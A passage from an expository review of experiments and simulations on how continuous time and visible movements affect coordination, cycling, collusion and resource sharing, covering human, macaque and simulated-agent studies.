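Some games have no stable outcome that people can easily find. In rock-paper-scissors, every choice loses to another, so a group that follows its incentives may cycle through the choices. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, observed such cycles in groups of eight. The cycles were clear when players adjusted gradually in continuous time, and faster and more erratic when they could switch instantly. They were weak or absent when the game was played in rounds. Average play was still fairly close to the Nash equilibrium. Together with the location experiment, this suggests that continuous time helps groups follow their incentives more closely, whether or not these lead to a stable outcome.

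Following incentives can also make cooperation harder. Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, compared rounds with continuous time in markets of two or three firms. Tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices up without an explicit agreement and profit at their customers' expense, was higher in rounds, whether firms chose prices or quantities. This is the opposite of the prisoner's dilemma result, and Horstmann concludes that the effect of timing depends on the game. This may be because firms with many prices to choose from can keep undercutting each other in small steps, but the experiments are too different for a comparison to establish this.

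Kephart and Rose (2015), in *Stability in Competition?*, report that two sellers who set both prices and locations cooperated more when they could respond quickly. Their prices remained volatile, but their locations stayed close together, as the theory of two sellers predicts.

The length of an experiment can matter as much as its timing. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) had two or three firms choose quantities for 1,200 rounds without telling them how payoffs worked. Within 50 rounds, markets were highly competitive. After about 100 rounds, firms began to produce less, and pairs eventually came close to full collusion. An experiment that stopped at round 50 would have suggested that these markets settle into competition.

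Continuous time made outcomes more efficient and earnings more equal when pairs shared a renewable supply of groundwater. In *Continuous versus Discrete Time in Dynamic Common Pool Resource Game Experiments* (Djiguemde, Dubois and colleagues, 2022), players earned money by pumping water, but pumping became more expensive as the water level fell. Pairs conserved more water in continuous time, while significantly more players in rounds pumped for immediate profit and ended up with little water.

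Djiguemde and colleagues also tested people who managed the water alone, and found no difference between rounds and continuous time. Continuous time helped only when players had someone else to respond to, so it did not simply make the water easier to manage.

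## Seeing the other player move: face-to-face experiments and simulated agents

In most of the experiments so far, players learned a partner's choice only once the partner had made it. People acting face to face can often see the choice sooner, because they can see which way an arm is reaching before it arrives. A slightly slower partner can then adjust their own choice to fit. Two recent experiments studied such movements by seating players on either side of a transparent screen. In one, trained monkeys stopped coordinating when they could no longer see their partner's hand. Neither experiment had people play the same game without seeing each other move, so neither can measure how much seeing the movements helps people. Simulated agents allow that comparison, but the result depends on what the programmers built into them.

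### Reaching for a colour

Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023), in *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies*, used a battle of the sexes game in which each player reached out and touched one of two coloured circles. In solo practice, each player had learned that one colour gave 2 units of reward and the other gave 1, and the better colour was different for the two players. When they played together, each earned 2 extra units if they touched the same circle.

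| | Insist on own colour | Give way |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist on own colour** | 2, 2 | 4, 3 |
| **Give way** | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |

The game had separate rounds. Once the circles appeared, both players had 1.5 seconds to touch one, and either could wait to see where the other was reaching. The colours changed sides at random, which gave pairs three ways to coordinate. They could stay with one colour, which always favoured the same player. They could both keep touching the circle on the same side of the screen, which shared the better payoff about equally over time. Or they could alternate between the colours.

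Moeller and colleagues tested 19 pairs of people, who played 300 or 400 rounds and had to work out the payoffs as they went. Ten pairs took turns, either every round or in longer blocks. Five settled on one player's colour, in two both players kept insisting on their own, and the last two never found a common pattern. Afterwards, 14 of the 20 people who had taken turns could explain the payoffs, compared with 1 of the other 18, so understanding the game probably mattered a lot.

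In pairs that took turns, one player also typically moved further ahead of the other, by about 103 milliseconds compared with 61 milliseconds in the remaining pairs. Moeller and colleagues used a formula to estimate the chance that the slower player could see the other's choice in time, which was about 89% for the longer gap and 61% for the shorter one. The formula relies on an assumption about how quickly people read a movement, but the difference suggests that people who took turns waited for each other more.

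With one exception, the faster player in these pairs didn't use speed to take the better payoff, and was about as likely to reach for the partner's colour as for their own. Most swaps also happened without a mismatched round in between, as they did when Zhao's pairs played the battle of the sexes in rounds.

Moeller and colleagues did not test human pairs who couldn't see each other's hands. They note that about 50–60% of people take turns in other versions of the game where players know the payoffs, and some of those versions used ordinary rounds. In their own experiment, 10 of 19 pairs took turns, which is no higher. But their players had to discover the payoffs themselves, which may have cancelled out a benefit from seeing each other move.

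### Monkeys that follow the faster partner

The same study tested nine pairs of rhesus macaques, drawn from six males rewarded with sips of liquid. None of the pairs took turns at first. Five settled on one colour, always the faster monkey's favourite. The other four settled on one side of the screen, which no human pair did. Both habits let a monkey choose without watching its partner. The median monkey pair earned 3.29 units per player out of a possible 3.5, about as much as the human pairs that coordinated well.

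Moeller and colleagues then had two of the monkeys play with a person who switched colours about every 20 rounds, whatever the monkey did. At first, both monkeys kept reaching for their own colour, but after several sessions they followed the person's choices. When the person was choosing the colour one monkey liked less, that monkey moved about a quarter of a second after the person. Otherwise, the two moved at almost the same time.

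In a further test, a barrier hid the person's hand but not the face for about a third of the session. Both monkeys went back to their own colour. The person kept switching in the same pattern as before, which the monkeys could have used to predict the next choice but evidently did not. This is the study's best evidence that seeing a movement helps, because the partner and the payoffs stayed the same throughout. However, the test covers only one-sided following, since the person never responded to the monkey.

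When the two trained monkeys played each other again, they took turns in long blocks in two of six sessions. The faster monkey reached for its own colour and the slower one followed. A monkey was more likely to give way in rounds when it had a higher estimated chance of seeing its partner's choice in time (a correlation of about 0.65). Between blocks, both monkeys often insisted on their own colours for a while, much like the challenges that produced most swaps in Zhao's continuous-time games.

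Learning to watch the other player had a drawback when that player had not learned to do the same. When trained monkeys played with untrained ones, three of the four pairs settled on a colour, and in all three the trained monkey gave way. Moeller and colleagues suggest it gave way because it had learned to follow, though three pairs are too few to be sure.

### Moving freely in a shared space

In Moeller's game, a person's reaching movement lasted about a third of a second and ended the round. In *Continuous dynamics of cooperation and competition in social decision-making* (Lewen, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025), players moved without interruption for two 20-minute blocks. They sat face to face, and each used a mouse to steer a small circle around a shared field that always contained three targets. The single target paid 7 cents to whichever player first reached it and stayed there for a second.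 The two joint targets paid only if both players stayed on them together. One joint target paid 5 cents to one player and 2 to the other, and the second reversed these amounts. A collected target reappeared at a random place, while the players and the other targets stayed where they were.

Choosing between the two joint targets is a battle of the sexes game, and the single target adds the option of competing. All three targets paid the pair 7 cents in total, so the payoffs did not favour cooperation or competition.

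Lewen and colleagues tested 62 pairs and analysed 58, excluding four that abruptly changed their behaviour after settling down. Of the 116 people analysed, 97 were men, because the researchers were also recruiting for a study of male hormones. Most pairs settled into a stable mix of targets within ten minutes.

| Type of pair | Single targets, as a share of all collected | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
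| Cooperative | 10% or less | 14 |
| Intermediate | Between 10% and 90% | 30 |
| Competitive | 90% or more | 14 |

Many of the intermediate pairs collected single targets about a third of the time. Two players who started from the same spot and always went to the nearest of three randomly placed targets would collect them at the same rate, so these pairs may mostly have been trying to travel less. Competitive pairs raced each other to the single target. Three of the cooperative pairs never collected it and strictly alternated between the two joint targets, however far away the next one was.

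Distance also helped to predict what a pair would do next. Guessing that a pair would collect the nearest target was right 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess. For a joint target, distance was measured from the player who was farther away. Accuracy rose to 78% when the prediction also used how often that pair chose single targets, and to 87% when it added the last two targets and what Lewen and colleagues call invitations. These averages include pairs that are very easy to predict. For a competitive pair, always guessing "single target" would be right at least 90% of the time.

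While one player was collecting the single target, the other could invite them to a joint target by going to it, or staying on it, and waiting. Partners accepted 88% of these invitations, and 79% even when the new single target was closer. Unlike a player who leads in a stag hunt, the waiting player gave up little, because they could not have collected anything during the second their partner was busy.

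These results don't explain why some pairs cooperated and others competed. The model takes each pair's preference for single targets from that pair's behaviour, so it predicts the next move of a pair whose type is already known. Differences in skill did not predict a pair's type either. Lewen and colleagues estimate that a player who won even slightly more of the races than their partner would have earned most by always competing. Many such players cooperated anyway, at an estimated cost of up to €8.70. The researchers suggest that personality or a few chance events early in the game may determine a pair's type, but they did not test either explanation.

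They also ran no version in rounds, so their results cannot show whether continuous time made pairs more cooperative. Players in ordinary rounds could not have made this kind of invitation, because neither player can move while the other is busy. But they might not have needed it, since the three pairs that alternated strictly did so without invitations, and players in rounds tend to alternate well.

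### When it pays to move first

A simulation can vary how much players see while keeping the rest of the game the same. Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020) did this in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, using the same payoffs as Moeller and colleagues. Their simulated players choose once per round, and each has a probability *p* of seeing the other's choice before making their own. If *p* is 0, neither sees the other's choice, as in an ordinary round. If both are equally fast on average, *p* can be at most 1/2, and at that maximum one of them always sees the other's choice before choosing.

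Suppose your partner insists on their own colour unless they see you insisting first, in which case they give way. If you have not seen your partner's choice, giving way earns you 3 for certain. Insisting earns 4 if your partner sees you in time, which has probability *p*, and 2 if neither of you sees the other, which has probability 1 − 2*p*. You therefore gain 1 in the first case and lose 1 in the second, so insisting is better if

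*p* > 1 − 2*p*, that is, if *p* > 1/3.

Above this threshold, the best reply to such a partner is to behave the same way. Whoever moves first gets their favourite, and the other follows.

Unakafov and colleagues then simulated a billion generations of players who remembered one previous round. Strategies spread if they earned more than average, and random mutation added new ones. Three kinds of strategy did well. Challengers keep insisting until one of them gives way by mistake, and that player then usually keeps giving way. Turn-takers alternate. Leader-followers use the rule just described, which some players mixed with challenging. The table shows each kind's average share of the population over 80 runs.

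| Chance of seeing the partner's choice first | Challengers | Turn-takers | Mixed | Leader-followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 57.1% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 34.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 37.5% | 31.8% | 26.1% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 24.9% | 0% | 74.6% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Players coordinated best when they were most likely to see each other's choices. This supports the possibility that Hawkins and Goldstone's pairs avoided most of their collisions because one player could see where the other was going, without needing to adjust continuously. The simulated players couldn't revise their choices within a round, so the model can't show what further adjustment would add.

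Leader-followers share fairly only if they are equally fast. Unakafov and colleagues assumed that they were, because speed is such an advantage in this game that evolution would push everyone to the fastest pace allowed. In the revision games of Calcagno and colleagues, however, the slower player won. The two results are consistent, since in both cases the winner is the player whose commitment the other has to accept.

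The trained monkeys behaved much as this model predicts, but the people did not. If the players in Moeller's turn-taking pairs were each the faster one about half the time, the formula for seeing a movement gives a *p* well above a third, and leader-followers should have dominated. But in nearly all of these pairs, the faster player often chose the partner's colour. The simulated players pursue only their own earnings and have a memory of one round. People may value an equal split for its own sake, or expect a partner to stop cooperating if they keep taking the better payoff.

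In the prisoner's dilemma, seeing the other's choice had the opposite effect. The most successful cooperative strategy made up about 80% of the population when *p* was 0.2, but only 4% when it was 0.5. Friedman and Oprea's players, by contrast, cooperated far more when they could see each other. The results differ because a simulated player who moves first can't take the choice back, so the second player can exploit it and the first can't respond until the next round. Seeing the first move is enough when the second player wants to fit in with it, but in a dilemma the first player also needs to be able to react.

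Van Doorn, Riebli and Taborsky (2014), in *Coaction versus reciprocity in continuous-time models of cooperation*, simulated animals that can respond to what a partner is doing at the moment. The animals differ in how ready they are to start cooperating and in how closely they copy the partner. Those that can respond at once do not have to cooperate first and risk getting nothing back. In the model, a delay in the information has the same effect as a higher cost of cooperating. If the delay is so long that the animals cannot coordinate at all, the model becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with alternating moves. Friedman and Oprea found the same kind of gradual change when they shortened the rounds. Van Doorn and colleagues' model is about whether cooperation can evolve, though, so it does not cover how two players would choose between a pair of unequal equilibria.

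An experiment with fish gave a less encouraging result. *Coaction vs. Reciprocal Cooperation Among Unrelated Individuals in Social Cichlids* tested pairs of a species that jointly digs out shelters and defends territory. Fish dug less while they could see their partner digging, but if the partner had helped in an earlier period, they started digging sooner in the next one. The model would have predicted that fish with quick information would match each other's effort. Instead, they saved effort and cooperated only after a delay.

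### A reflex and a learner

Freire and colleagues built an agent specifically to reproduce what people did in the Battle of the Exes. It has two layers. The reactive layer steers during a round, and the adaptive layer learns from one round to the next. A round works like this:

1. The adaptive layer starts from how the last round ended for the agent, which is either the better payoff, the worse payoff or a tie.
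2. It picks one of three actions, with probabilities that depend on past success. The actions are "go to the better target", "go to the worse target" and "none".
3. The first two actions switch off the agent's attraction to the other target. "None" leaves both attractions on.
4. The reactive layer then drives two wheels. A target on the agent's right speeds up the left wheel, which turns the agent towards it. Another agent on the right speeds up the right wheel, which turns it away.
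5. At the end of the round, the adaptive layer compares the reward with what it expected and adjusts the probabilities.

The comparison in the last step uses a standard method called temporal-difference learning. If *r* is the reward, *V*(old) the value the agent had learned to expect after the previous outcome, and *V*(new) the value it expects after this one, the error is

*e* = *r* + 0.4*V*(new) − *V*(old).

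The expected value *V*(old) then changes by 0.15*e*, and the weight of the chosen action changes by 0.45*e* but never falls below zero. The probability of an action is its weight plus 1, divided by the sum of all three weights plus 3. For example, if an agent that has learned nothing yet goes to the better target and earns 4, the error is 4 and the weight rises to 1.8. After the same kind of outcome, it will then choose that action with probability 2.8/4.8, or 58%, instead of 33%. A reward of 2 would raise the probability only to 49%.

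Freire and colleagues ran 50 pairs of agents in each of the original four conditions. Agents that could not change course used only the adaptive layer, while those playing in real time used both layers. The table compares the results with Hawkins and Goldstone's human data. Lower surprisal means more predictable play.

| | Efficiency: people | Model | Fairness: people | Model | Surprisal: people | Model |
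|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, real time | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| High stakes, fixed choice | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.16 |
| Low stakes, real time | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Low stakes, fixed choice | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.18 |

In real time, the model avoided ties about as well as people did, but only when it had both its reactive layer and its learning layer. Agents with only the reactive layer had an efficiency of 0.46 at high stakes and 0.51 at low stakes.

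Without the reflex, the agents tied in more than half of all rounds, slightly more often than two people tossing coins would and far more often than the human pairs with fixed choices. The model therefore exaggerates the benefit of real-time play. Changing course raised efficiency by about 15 percentage points for people and by more than 40 for the agents. People are much better than this adaptive layer at learning to coordinate from one round to the next, so they depend less on changing course.

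The agents could not learn to let the location of the better target decide who gets it. The adaptive layer tracks who got which payoff and chooses between the better and the worse target, so it cannot represent a rule like "always go to the top". Human pairs who could not change course used that rule more than real-time pairs did, which may partly explain why the model does so badly in that condition. Freire and colleagues add that people can grasp the idea of taking turns as a whole, while the agent has to learn separately what to do after each outcome.

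The match on fairness means little in real time, because guessing would produce about the same score at high stakes. Agents with only the reactive layer scored 0.71 and 0.74. The score of 0.50 for high-stakes agents with fixed choices is more informative, because it suggests that one agent often dominated, as in the human pairs.

The agents' play was far less predictable than people's. Like people's, it was most predictable in real time at high stakes. But the agents did not reproduce the most unusual human result, that real-time play at low stakes was less predictable than play with fixed choices. Freire and colleagues' comparison does not show this difference because it uses the human average that appears to be misprinted.

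The good results show that two players can avoid most collisions with a simple reflex and a simple way of learning, without any idea of what the other is thinking, but not that people do it this way. Freire and colleagues chose the learning rates by searching for values that fitted the same human data, so the agreement partly reflects that fitting. The reflex also suits this game, because the exes need to swerve away from each other. Freire and colleagues note that in the ordinary battle of the sexes, where the players want to meet, the agent would need a reflex that attracts it to the other player.

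A similar caution applies to their prediction that people will rely more on learned strategies as the better target becomes more valuable. They tested this by raising the better payoff and leaving the other at 1, which also raised the average reward. Larger rewards move the agent away from its starting probabilities faster, as the example with 4 and 2 shows. Doubling both payoffs would have the same effect, even though their ratio would stay the same. Simulations that kept the average reward constant would show how much of the result depends on the difference between the targets.

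Existing data could be used to test the model more strictly. Hawkins and Goldstone recorded when players turned away from the better target, but Freire and colleagues fitted only totals for the whole game. If the agents also turned away at the same times as people, and did so earlier as the rounds went on, the two layers would explain more convincingly how people coordinate. Freire and colleagues also suggest that early successes due to the reflex help agents form a convention sooner. They could check this by switching off the reactive layer halfway through a game and counting the ties that follow.
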